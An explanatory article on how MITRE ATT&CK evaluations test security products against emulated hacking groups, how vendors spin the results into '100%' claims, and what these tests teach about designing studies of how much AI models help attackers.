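# What security vendors' attack tests teach about measuring how much AI helps attackers

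## What does adversary emulation test, and what is AI uplift?

Adversary emulation tests computer defences by replaying a known attacker's documented methods against them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the best-known public programme of this kind. Since 2018 its staff have chosen one or two real hacking groups for each round, rebuilt those groups' typical attacks on a laboratory network, and published what each commercial security product recorded or blocked. Vendors volunteer their products and, according to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE does not rank them.

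AI uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI model and what the same attacker achieves without it. Some AI developers include uplift in their safety policies. One such policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its hacking threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The concern is that a model would let a moderately skilled person, with perhaps an undergraduate's grasp of the subject, find valuable new software flaws and automate their use. Measuring uplift to see whether a model has crossed such a threshold requires attacks, a target and some defences, all of which a vendor test also uses.

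### ATT&CK and EDR

Emulation needs a record of what real attackers do, such as MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour sorted into tactics (aims), techniques (ways of reaching an aim) and procedures (concrete implementations). ATT&CK itself grew out of emulation. From 2010, MITRE gave researchers a live part of its own corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them, on the assumption that the intruder was already inside. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the main measure of success in those exercises: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" Both teams needed common names for attacker behaviour, and the first version of ATT&CK, from September 2013, supplied them.

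The catalogue's first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Its section on company networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, with entries on 178 hacking groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The October 2026 release added an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

Password theft shows how the levels fit together. An intruder who has taken over one computer usually wants account details that will open others. This aim is a tactic called credential access. One technique for achieving it is credential dumping, which means copying the credentials that the operating system keeps for its own use. A sub-technique is more specific, such as copying them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is what a particular attacker did on a particular victim's machine. Strom and colleagues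 give the example of the group APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to get at that memory. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the tactic the "why" and the technique the "how".

A technique may have many procedures, and nobody can list them all in advance because attackers keep changing them. A product that catches one procedure may miss another for the same technique. For this reason, Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and call full coverage of it unrealistic. Some techniques should not trigger alerts. Intruders look up a computer's network settings to learn where they are, but technicians do the same when fixing a connection, and an alert each time would overwhelm analysts. For such behaviour, defenders may want only a record that it happened, known as telemetry.

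The products in MITRE's main evaluations are mostly endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems, which record activity on computers, raise alerts and can block attacks. An endpoint is any device on the network, such as a workstation, phone or server. Young's memorandum *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (2021), which told US federal agencies how to adopt EDR, describes it as combining continuous real-time monitoring and data collection with automated, rules-based analysis and response. Buyers have dozens of similar products to choose from and few ways to tell them apart. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason independent tests matter.

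### Scripts, red teams and ranges

Testers follow an emulation plan, which is an ordered script of actions. A speaker in SC Magazine's *Adversary emulation tutorial showcases benefits of red teams using real-world TTPs* compares it to a playbook in the style of one attacker's campaign, which a team can rerun to see whether defences have improved or worsened. Several other exercises resemble emulation, but their results mean different things.

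A red team also attacks a system with its owner's consent, but it doesn't follow a script. Strom and colleagues define red teaming as applying an adversarial mindset, without known threat intelligence, to reach an objective undetected. When the first route fails, the team looks for another. An emulation can show whether a defence detects a given set of known behaviours, while a free-form red team shows whether some capable people could get through by whatever route they found.

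Breach and attack simulation uses software to run attack actions from a library automatically and repeatedly. It overlaps with emulation. *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) lists several open-source tools for combining such actions into sequences, including MITRE's Caldera, and notes that Caldera takes some of its actions from another tool's library. But a simulation need not imitate any one attacker group. It may just run common techniques every night to check that the alarms still work.

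Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions, and AI evaluators adopted them early. The player connects to a vulnerable server and scores by finding a hidden string of text, the flag, which a computer can check automatically. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what such tasks usually leave out. Most run only on Linux servers. The few machines are all visible to one another, so the player has little to explore, and there is seldom any monitoring to evade. The score is all or nothing unless the graders add checkpoints.

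A cyber range is an isolated network built to resemble a real one, where testers can run and record attacks. Ghanem's team builds ranges with several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and working defensive tools. Success on a range can mean achieving an effect, such as getting data out, rather than just finding a string, as in a capture-the-flag task. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) accordingly keeps flag tasks and range exercises in separate categories. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) complain that public benchmarks mostly test isolated skills because few researchers have access to an open range with many machines. A range is only the environment for an attack, so testers, a red team or an AI agent working alone can each run an emulation plan on it.

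### Uplift as a difference

For any outcome that an evaluator can put a number on, uplift is

U = E[outcome with the model] − E[outcome without it],

for the same attackers, target, defenders and time. E stands for the expected value, the average over many attempts, since one attempt may succeed or fail by luck. The conditions after the formula do most of the work. If the group with the model also had an extra week, or faced a sleepier security team, U would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the week or the team.

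Researchers can't fairly compare the same attacker with and without the model, because a person who has broken into a network once knows the way in. They therefore assign people at random to a group with the model or a group without it, so that the two groups are alike on average. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run such experiments, and 15 of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised controlled trials.

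"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that leading organisations define it differently. Some count any gain in human performance, others count only help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next. The word also suggests that the result must be positive, and Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some trials have found no improvement from access to AI. In the formula, U can be zero or negative.

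Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. The ratio and the difference can rank the same results differently. Suppose access to a model raises the share of attackers who reach their goal from 1% to 5%. The difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 5. A rise from 40% to 60% gives a larger difference, 20 points, but a smaller ratio, 1.5. A ratio makes results on unlike tasks easier to compare and highlights gains by people who could do almost nothing before. It becomes infinite when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag for a new capability. The difference stays finite and is closer to what a defender needs to know, which is how many more attacks will succeed.

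Neither form is the same as a model's own score. For example, a model might complete 60% of the tasks on a range by itself. If skilled attackers complete 60% with their usual tools and 65% with the model, their uplift is 5 points. If novices complete none unaided and 60% with the same model, their uplift is 60 points. People who write poor prompts may also complete fewer tasks with a model than it would complete alone, and one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI.

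Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows where the joint result comes from. In the invented example, the novices with the model do exactly as well as the model alone, so they are only passing on its work. This is still real uplift, because they would not have had that work without the model. The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to tools, keeps its notes and lets it act over many steps. A chat window and a good harness around the same model are in effect two different treatments, so a study has to state which one its participants had.

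### What attackers have without the model

The second term of the formula needs as much care as the first because it depends on the baseline, which is the tools and information that attackers in the comparison group have without the model. Real attackers have search engines, published research, manuals, and free software that already automates much of an intrusion. If the comparison group had none of this, U would overstate the model's contribution by including the benefit of facts that a search would have turned up and tools that anyone can download. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want the people-alone group to keep its ordinary resources.

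Even ordinary resources are hard to define. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured gain is relative to some earlier tool. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, notes that comparison groups in uplift studies usually keep basic internet access. But search engines now include AI, and the web contains a lot of AI-written text, so a group "without AI" may still get some help from it. Participants can also break the rules at home in a way that patients in a drug trial cannot.

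Whether the baseline should include older AI models depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what releasing a new model would add should include the models attackers can already get. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed hacking should exclude them. The same new model could show a small uplift against the first baseline and a large one against the second. Updating the baseline every year can also hide how much more capable attackers have become overall, because each new model adds little to the last. One of the interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem.

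### Which outcomes to compare

The formula leaves the outcome open, and at least five are worth measuring.

- Success: whether the attacker reaches the goal, or how many stages of the attack they complete. With a simple yes or no, U is a change in probability.
- Time: how long the attacker takes to reach the goal or a given stage. A helpful model makes this number smaller, so uplift appears as a negative U unless the analyst reverses the sign. Attackers who never finish have no finishing time, and leaving them out would flatter whichever group failed more often.
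- Cost: wages, computing and the model's own fees. A model may add nothing to what an expert can do and still let a cheaper person do it.
- Stealth: whether the defenders notice, and how far the attack has gone by then. This needs a target with working monitoring.
- Number of targets: how many organisations the same people can attack in the same time. An experiment with a single target cannot show it.

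AI can improve one outcome for an attacker while worsening or barely changing another. An attacker who uses AI to move twice as fast may also set off twice as many alarms, and a model that helps little with any single break-in may let a small crew attempt hundreds. A finding of "no uplift" therefore applies only to the outcomes the testers measured.

### Fixed attacker, fixed defence

The vendor test varies the defence and keeps the attacker fixed, while an uplift test keeps the defence fixed and varies whether the attacker has the model. If Y(a, d) is the outcome when attacker a meets defence d, MITRE compares Y(a, d₁) with Y(a, d₂), and an uplift test compares Y(a with the model, d) with Y(a without it, d). Each product in a MITRE round faces the same emulated attack, so if one raises an alert and another doesn't, the difference comes from the products and their settings.

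*COHORT* (2026), which describes a system for hardening company networks, explains why the system uses a fixed attacker. It replays the same scripted attack before and after each change to the network, so any difference in the attacker's progress comes from the change. It deliberately excludes attackers who would re-plan when they met a new defence, because their choices would also affect the result. In an uplift test, the attackers' choices are part of what the model may change, and the network, the security products and the defending staff must stay the same.

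Both tests can be judged on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is said to measure) and external validity (whether its results hold outside the test conditions). The number of attack actions a product detects may not measure how well it protects a company, and a product that did well against one group's methods may do worse against another's. The same doubts apply to the laboratory networks used in uplift studies. One practitioner running a hacking study told Paskov and colleagues that if the setting is not realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

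## How does a MITRE ATT&CK evaluation work?

MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* splits a round into nine stages, from selecting a threat to publishing the results. MITRE Engenuity is a subsidiary of MITRE that ran the programme in the early 2020s. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that the evaluation team has 12 to 15 people.

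### Choosing the attacker and writing the script

MITRE first picks a real hacking group to imitate. Its threat intelligence staff search published reports, malware samples and alerts for a group that threatens many organisations and that MITRE can imitate well. For the 2022 round, MITRE (2022) chose Wizard Spider, a criminal ransomware gang, and Sandworm, a Russian group that had attacked Ukrainian electricity companies. Both encrypt their victims' files, Wizard Spider for ransom and Sandworm to destroy the data. MITRE (2023) then chose Turla, a Russia-based group that has infected institutions in more than 50 countries, partly for its stealth and partly because there was so much public reporting on its methods. Because emulation depends on such reporting, a group that investigators have barely described is a poor choice, however dangerous it is.

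The analysts then break the group's known behaviour into ATT&CK techniques and arrange them into a complete intrusion. According to Trifiletti, developers on the attacking side write custom tools for it and work with infrastructure staff on a victim network. Detection engineers examine the same attack from the defender's side to work out what a product should detect, what data would support the detection, and how to keep false alarms down.

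The finished emulation plan consists of steps, each with several substeps. A substep is a single action tied to one technique, and MITRE reports detections for each substep. The plan that imitated two criminal groups, Carbanak and FIN7, had 20 steps and 174 substeps. MITRE's staff carry out some techniques by more than one procedure, but a plan with 100 to 200 substeps can only sample the ways to carry out each technique.

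According to Clancy, MITRE runs the attacks with Caldera, its own emulation software. After a round based on APT29, a group that analysts link to the Russian government, MITRE (2020) released a do-it-yourself version of the round for Caldera, which let companies that couldn't afford a red team run the same attack on their own systems.

### What vendors know in advance

Vendors apply to take part, pay for the evaluation, and deploy their products on MITRE's network. They have usually known in advance which attacker MITRE would imitate. MITRE named APT29 when it invited applications for that round, and it named Carbanak and FIN7 as the next groups when it published the APT29 results. A vendor could therefore spend months reading the same public reports as MITRE's analysts. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations effectively an open-book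 test. Before the 2025 results came out, Infosecurity Magazine could describe the two scenarios only as a financially motivated criminal collective and a Chinese-aligned espionage operation, but even those descriptions rule out many groups.

MITRE's staff decide which of a group's procedures to use, in what order and with which custom tools. A vendor that knows the group's name can prepare for the group's habits, but it has to guess at many of the exact actions.

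MITRE has also run a closed-book test, in which providers did not know what threats they would face. This was in a separate programme for managed security services, companies that monitor their customers' systems. SoS-VO's *MITRE's MDR Stress-Test Winners Combine Human Intelligence and AI for Stronger Cybersecurity* describes the closed-book test as the more accurate guide to how a vendor would perform for a customer.

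Advance knowledge matters most when MITRE's tests include people. The APT29 round gave credit for detections by a vendor's human analysts, which was a disputed choice. *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results*, by CyCraft, a vendor that took part, explains the objection that analysts who already know the attacker's identity and actions can read them into the data. MITRE dropped this detection category from the next round.

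### Detection, retests and protection

Testing one product takes several days, starting with the detection runs. In 2022, vendors had to turn off blocking in their products for the two days of detection runs, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2022 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations Results* (2022). MITRE ran the Wizard Spider attack on the first day and the Sandworm attack on the second. If blocking had been on, a product that stopped an attack early would have left no evidence of how well it could detect the later stages.

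The vendor's staff are present throughout and talk openly with the testers. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' coverage of the first round, MITRE said that the vendor shows its detections and describes how it made them, and MITRE then verifies them. The testers may also suggest how the product might have detected something. MITRE calls this approach "purple teaming" because the attacking (red) and defending (blue) sides cooperate. It gives a fuller picture of what a product can do, but the vendor's own experts are operating it, and a customer's analyst, busy with other alerts, might never find what they find.

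Vendors then get a chance to fix failures. In 2024, they had a day after the detection runs to change configurations and retest, according to *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers. They could add detection rules, collect more telemetry or change what the product displayed. Because they had already seen the attack, a successful retest shows what the product can detect once its makers know what to look for.

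The protection run comes last, with blocking switched on. MITRE introduced it in the Carbanak and FIN7 round. Shen and colleagues list three possible results for each action: the product blocked it, the product had a sensor but did not block it, or the product had no sensor on that kind of machine. The Turla round had 13 protection tests, according to eSecurity Planet (2023), and MITRE recorded the step at which each product stopped the attack.

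MITRE then processes the results, takes feedback from the vendors, and publishes everything on a public website. Readers can look up a substep, see screenshots of what a product displayed, and compare vendors.

### How MITRE records a substep

MITRE puts the product's response to each substep in a detection run into one of six categories. Shen and colleagues define them as follows for the 2022 round.

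- Not applicable: the vendor has no sensor on that kind of machine, so the product could not have recorded anything.
- None: a sensor is in place, but no data shows that the event happened.
- Telemetry: the product has a record of the event, with no judgement that it was malicious.
- General: the product flags the event as malicious but does not explain why or how the attacker did it.
- Tactic: the product flags the event and gives the attacker's probable aim.
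- Technique: the product flags the event and gives both the aim and the method.

MITRE adds these up in two main ways. Visibility is the number of substeps with at least telemetry, and analytic coverage is the number with something better than telemetry. Strictly speaking, an analytic detection at least partly explains why or how the attacker acted, but the published total for analytic coverage also includes general alerts.

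A detection can also carry a modifier noting how the vendor obtained it. "Delayed" means that it arrived after MITRE's limit for real time because it needed further processing. Kaspersky, another vendor, gives the example of a detection that a human expert produced afterwards, and says that slow data transfer or a lost connection doesn't count as a delay. In 2024, the modifier applied when a person had to add to an automatic detection before it met MITRE's criteria, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*. "Configuration change" means that the vendor altered the product during the evaluation to get the result. Palo Alto Networks argues that buyers should treat results with either modifier only as background information, because a real security team can't replay an attack it missed.

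Suppose one substep is the password theft described earlier, from the memory of the Windows login process. Product A records that a program read this memory but raises no alert. The vendor's engineer finds the record in a search and shows it to the testers, so MITRE classifies the detection as "telemetry". Product B raises an alert titled "Credential Dumping" and identifies the program responsible, so MITRE classifies the detection as "technique". MITRE's earlier criteria, reproduced by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, include a "Credential Dumping" alert as a sample detection. The substep counts towards visibility for both products but towards analytic coverage only for B.

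On the retest day, A's vendor writes a rule that turns the stored record into an alert with the same title. MITRE runs the substep again and enters "technique" for A too, with the configuration-change modifier. A reader who ignores the modifier will see the same result for both products, even though in a real theft the other product would have warned the customer, while A, before the change, would only have kept a record that somebody might have looked up later.

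A higher category is not always better. Forrester points out that one technique in the 2024 test was opening a Unix shell, the command window that administrators use all day. A product that labels every such event as an attack technique would earn the top category but raise constant false alarms in an office.

### Seven rounds

The years in the table are MITRE's own labels and can differ from the publication date. For example, MITRE released the results of the 2019 round in April 2020.

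| Round | Attackers imitated | Vendors | Size of the detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 | 136 substeps |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | 134 substeps |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | 174 substeps |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | 109 substeps |
| 2023 | Turla | 30, of whom 29 published results | 143 substeps |
| 2024 | LockBit and CL0P ransomware; North Korean attacks on Macs | 19 | 31, 16 and 14 techniques in the three scenarios |
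| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | two scenarios |

Published dates and vendor counts conflict. Infosecurity Magazine and Techzine both say the programme started in 2019, but MITRE (2018) announced the first results on 29 November 2018. Those results covered seven vendors' products, and five more vendors joined the APT3 round later. MITRE's 2022 announcement gives 12 vendors for the APT29 round, which must be a mistake, because the 2020 announcement names 21.

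The number of vendors in the Turla round is harder to establish. AMTSO, an industry body for testing standards, lists 31 in its entry *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2023), while MITRE's announcement lists 30, without Cisco. According to a presentation by Palo Alto Networks (2024), 31 vendors signed up, but Cisco and Check Point chose not to have their results published, which explains most of the difference. The substep counts for that round, 76 in one scenario and 67 in the other, come from Sophos, another participant.

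Even where the counts are certain, they can't be compared across rounds. The APT3 round used different categories, including "enrichment" and "specific behaviour", and Shen and colleagues note that MITRE never matched most of them to the later ones. The counting rules also changed. Up to and including the Carbanak and FIN7 round, a product could collect several detections for one substep, and the 29 products in that round averaged about 1.5 per substep (7,350 in total). In 2022 MITRE kept only the most informative detection for each substep, and the average fell to about 0.95. Anyone who read the raw totals as a trend would conclude that the products had suddenly become worse. Clancy says the evaluations are not a benchmark for tracking progress over time because each round differs so much from the one before.

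### New measures in 2024

Until 2024, a vendor could improve its results by making its product raise alerts about almost everything, because the detection test did little to penalize this. Some products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. MITRE responded by running harmless activity alongside the attack and counting false positives, the alerts that this activity set off. Some of the activity came from AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on Macs that attackers also use. In remarks that MITRE reposted from the news site CyberScoop, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

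MITRE also began publishing alert volume, meaning the number of alerts a product raised in each scenario and how severe the product rated them. Readers could now see the difference between two products with the same detections if one raised a handful of alerts and the other raised hundreds.

MITRE also changed the protection run, because when a product blocks the first step of a long attack, testers can't see how it would handle the rest. It replaced the long attack with micro-emulations, which are short sequences of techniques that real attackers often use together. In one of them, the attacker packed files into an archive and sent them out of the network, much as an employee does when backing up a folder to an outside server. Forrester warns against expecting a product to block every micro-emulation, because some are not necessarily malicious.

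### New ground in 2025

The 2025 round tested more than endpoints. According to MITRE (2025), it was the first with attacks in the cloud and the first to include reconnaissance, the ATT&CK tactic in which attackers gather information about a target. The 2024 attacks all started after the intruder already had access. The first 2025 scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access and then moves quickly through a company's cloud services. The second imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group that stays hidden for long periods.

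Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a larger and more realistic network, with attacks on email and on the systems that log employees in. The network also included unmanaged devices, such as a contractor's laptop, that did not have the security product installed. Many of the vendors lacked visibility into these devices.

This realism made the products harder to compare. In earlier rounds, most vendors had brought an EDR tool. In 2025, Trend Micro combined modules for endpoints, networks and the cloud, while Cyberani used several tools from its managed service. Every vendor still faced the same attack, but a difference in results might now reflect how many products a vendor had installed rather than how good any one of them was.

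MITRE planned seven protection tests for the round. The tests measured how much the attacker had achieved before the product blocked the attack, such as whether they had already stolen credentials. One test contained only harmless activity, so the products should have blocked nothing, but those from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something.

### The test that MITRE dropped

One of the seven protection tests has no results. It concerned the identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and confirms it to the company's other systems. An administrator can set an identity provider to trust another organisation's, for example so that new colleagues can log in after a merger. An intruder with administrator rights can change the same settings to let in their own accounts. Forrester reports that MITRE dropped the test because legitimate administration is hard to tell from an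 attack.

The two actions may look identical on the computer but differ in who wanted the change and why. A real company can find this out by asking the administrator, looking for an approved request, or noticing that nobody in that role has ever touched the setting before. A laboratory network that exists for a few days has little of this history. Similarly, Forrester noted that the 2024 protection tests left out the tuning that a product receives over time as it builds a baseline of normal behaviour.

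MITRE's staff knew that the action was hostile because they had written the script, but the products could detect only the action itself. The test would have given products credit for blocking it, even though the same rule might lock out real administrators, and failed products that allowed it, even though allowing it was sensible. MITRE was probably right to drop the test, but doing so left a gap in the results at a point where intruders such as Scattered Spider do serious damage.

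### The 2026 round

MITRE was planning the 2026 enterprise round before it published the 2025 results. Trifiletti promises to consult vendors and practitioners more on the design and the measures. Clancy said MITRE would revive its lapsed yearly forum with vendors, and conceded that the team may have made the 2025 test too hard. By then Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn. In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026).

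There is little firm news about the 2026 round. Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced in May that it was taking part in the 2026 evaluations. But it sells a managed service, and MITRE lists it as a participant in an earlier managed-services round, so the announcement may not be about the enterprise test. MITRE appears to have published no enterprise results for 2026 by the start of December. The results are not yet late, since those of the previous two rounds came out around 10 December.

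### Why MITRE does not rank the products

MITRE gives no scores, rankings or ratings in any round. In the 2018 statement that Security Affairs quoted, it said this was because a product that suits one buyer may not suit another. A bank with analysts on duty all night may want as much telemetry as it can get, while a small firm with no analysts may prefer a product that raises few alerts and blocks attacks by itself. A single ranking would have to favour one of these buyers over the other.

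The policy also suits the way MITRE works with vendors. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the evaluation as a collaboration in which testers work with each vendor separately and document its approach to detection. Vendors might be less willing to discuss their failures with testers who were going to rank them.

Shen and colleagues give another reason not to use a simple score, though not in defence of MITRE. They redrew part of the Wizard Spider and Sandworm attack as a graph of causes and effects. In one substep, the attacker loaded a malicious file that the following actions depended on, so a product that missed it would have trouble connecting the start of the attack to the rest. Missing a different file, loaded elsewhere in the attack, would not have broken such a link, but a plain count gives the two substeps equal weight.

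The drawback is that somebody else has to interpret the data. Forrester finds that many security staff struggle with this, partly because MITRE has never said which outcomes indicate better performance. MITRE allows outsiders to publish analyses but does not endorse or check them. Vendors are usually the first to publish one. Forrester recalls that a vendor emailed it within minutes of the release of the Carbanak and FIN7 results, announcing that the vendor had "dominated" the evaluation.

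## How can several vendors claim 100% from the same test?

Several vendors can claim 100% because MITRE publishes counts without saying which percentage matters. Each vendor chooses what to count, what qualifies as a detection and whether to include retests. TechSpective (2025) compares the results to a baseball player's batting record against left-handed pitchers on Tuesdays in August. Such a statistic can be true without showing who the best player is.

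### One product, four percentages

The security company CrowdStrike announced that its product had achieved "100% detection coverage" in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, because the product had raised at least one alert in each of the attack's 20 steps. Shen and colleagues counted the 174 substeps instead. The product missed 22 of them, made 88 visible without raising an alert, and raised an alert on the other 64.

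| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with at least one alert | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Substeps with at least telemetry | 152 / 174 | 87.4% |
| Visible substeps with an alert | 64 / 152 | 42.1% |
| All substeps with an alert | 64 / 174 | 36.8% |

Shen and colleagues say that CrowdStrike's claim does not match the evaluation results. The claim is accurate for steps, and CrowdStrike mentions the 174 substeps in the same announcement, but a reader who sees "100% detection coverage" will probably assume that the product missed nothing.

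Shen and colleagues also report an analytic coverage of 46.2% for this product, which does not match their own counts. Their formula divides the substeps with an alert by the visible substeps, which gives 42.1%. A miscounted alert would not explain the 46.2%, because no whole number of substeps out of the 152 visible or the 174 in total rounds to that figure. Their visibility figure of 87.4% does match the counts. Finding the error would require MITRE's data for each substep, but both coverage figures are well below the other products' average of 69.8%.

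Steps in this round had nearly nine substeps on average. A product that raised just one alert in each step would have caught 20 of 174 substeps, or 11.5%, and its vendor could have made the same claim as CrowdStrike.

Counting steps can still make sense, because defenders can start investigating after one good alert, and more alerts about the same intrusion may only slow them down. CrowdStrike argues that analysts have no time to sift through raw events, and says its product cut separate alerts by 90% by grouping related signals into incidents. WithSecure's *Carbanak+FIN7* makes a similar argument from the same round. WithSecure's product had no analytic detection in step 12, but it had already raised a high-severity alert in step 11 and it detected the attacker again in step 13.

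WithSecure's product also saw 152 of the 174 substeps, which WithSecure reported as 87%. Two vendors therefore publicized the same level of visibility as 100% and 87%.

Counting steps is less useful for judging whether an analyst could reconstruct the whole attack. In the 2022 round, Rapid7's *InsightIDR Drives Strong Signal-to-Noise* (2022) reported coverage of 18 out of 19 phases, including telemetry. Shen and colleagues checked whether the substeps each product recorded in that round formed chains of cause and effect. The attack involved six computers, so a complete record should have formed six chains. Rapid7's record formed 13, so several links between the attacker's actions were missing.

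The choice of unit can distort an uplift study in the same way. Suppose an attack has 20 stages and 174 actions. Attackers without a model complete one action in each of 10 stages, while attackers with the model complete one in each of the 20. The uplift is 50 percentage points if the researchers count every stage in which the attacker completed an action, but less than 6 points if they count actions.

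Some claims are based on the number of detections, which has no fixed maximum because one substep could produce several. SC Magazine's *Vendors are getting better at spotting malicious execution techniques* noted that Check Point had the most detections in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, with 330 across 174 substeps. CyCraft warns that a high count may just mean more noise.

### Whether telemetry counts as detection

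SentinelOne's product recorded every substep in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, but it produced only telemetry for some of them. SentinelOne's *MITRE ATT&CK Framework (Engenuity)* reports 174 of 174 substeps for visibility and 159 of 174, or 91.4%, for analytic coverage. Techzine based its headline, *SentinelOne has perfect score in MITRE ATT&CK evaluation*, on the visibility figure alone.

*Latest MITRE EDR Evaluations Contain Some Surprises* (Shread, 2021) ranked the products by visibility. SentinelOne came first and Palo Alto Networks second, with 169 of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike made the top ten, although its product raised alerts on little more than a third of the substeps. A ranking by analytic coverage would have placed it much lower.

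In 2022, SentinelOne could claim 99% even by the stricter measure, because its product had analytic detections for 108 of 109 substeps. According to Techzine, no other vendor reported as many. But TechSpective (2022) wrote that Cybereason had achieved perfect scores in nearly every aspect of the same round. MITRE had not named a main measure, so readers had no official way to choose between the two claims.

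The dispute over telemetry came up again in the 2023 round. Techzine reports that only Palo Alto Networks claimed a "perfect score", while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage by a looser reading that included parts of the attack their products had logged as telemetry without raising alerts. Yet CrowdStrike claimed 100% analytic detection as well as 100% visibility, which seems to contradict Techzine's account. They could both be right if CrowdStrike was again counting steps rather than substeps. According to Cynet, the round had 19 steps and 143 substeps, so a product could have raised an alert in every step and still have logged many substeps only as telemetry.

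Sometimes a vendor is right to record an event without raising an alert. WithSecure counted how often two events from the attack occurred on computers in its own environment during one week. Users opened Word from the Windows desktop 8,644 times, but Word never started a scripting program, which it rarely has a legitimate reason to do. WithSecure therefore only recorded the first event and raised an alert for the second. This lowered its analytic coverage but spared its analysts thousands of false alarms.

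Calling both of these "detections" hides a difference in who does the work, since telemetry helps only if an analyst goes looking for it.

### Retests, delays and missing sensors

CyCraft found that 24 of the 29 vendors in the Carbanak and FIN7 round had made configuration changes, with an average of 28 each and a maximum of 88. These changes accounted for 9% of all detections. About two thirds of the detections gained this way were in the highest category, "technique", so the retests improved the vendors' analytic coverage as well as their visibility.

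Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation Round 3* (2021) recommends leaving these detections out of comparisons. The advice suited Palo Alto Networks, which had made no configuration changes and so would lose no detections.

Leaving out every retest can be too harsh. WithSecure had forgotten to install its sensor on one of the test computers, so it installed the sensor and MITRE repeated the substeps. Those detections carry the configuration-change modifier even though WithSecure had not changed the product's settings. A vendor that writes a new rule after watching the attack gets the same modifier, but its result is much weaker evidence of what the product would have caught without that rule.

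For the 2025 round, CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. According to a footnote, the detection results come from the configuration-change run. The main chart in the accompanying post (CrowdStrike, 2025) also shows coverage after all the runs had finished. The product may have done just as well at the first attempt, but a buyer can't tell from the advertised results or the chart.

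The protection figure also covers fewer attacks than there are numbered tests, because MITRE discarded Protection Test 2 for all vendors and Protection Test 6 contained only harmless activity.

Late alerts are harder for a buyer to adjust for. CyCraft counted 21 vendors with delayed detections in the Carbanak and FIN7 round. Delayed detections count as much toward visibility and analytic coverage as immediate ones, unless the reader removes them. Shen and colleagues point out that MITRE doesn't publish the length of each delay, so a buyer who could accept an alert after five minutes but not after five hours can't tell which results to keep.

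MITRE marks some substeps "not applicable" because the vendor has no sensor for that kind of machine. Seven of the 29 vendors in this round did not support Linux. Suppose one of their products saw 150 of the 174 substeps, and 14 of the 24 it missed were on Linux. Its visibility would be 86.2% of the whole attack, or 93.8% of the 160 substeps on machines it supports. A company that uses only Windows could reasonably prefer the second figure, but a company with Linux servers needs the first.

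Palo Alto Networks notes that vendors must say before the evaluation which systems they will not cover, so they can't declare a substep not applicable after their product misses it. But MITRE's rule does not stop vendors from leaving substeps marked not applicable out of the percentages they advertise.

Vendors can also add conditions to a claim until no competitor meets them all. Cynet called itself the only vendor in the 2024 round with 100% protection and 100% visibility without false positives or configuration changes. Removing any one of these four conditions might have let in a competitor. The visibility score also counted telemetry. In *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Cynet accuses other vendors of making selective comparisons and advertising 100% scores without proper context.

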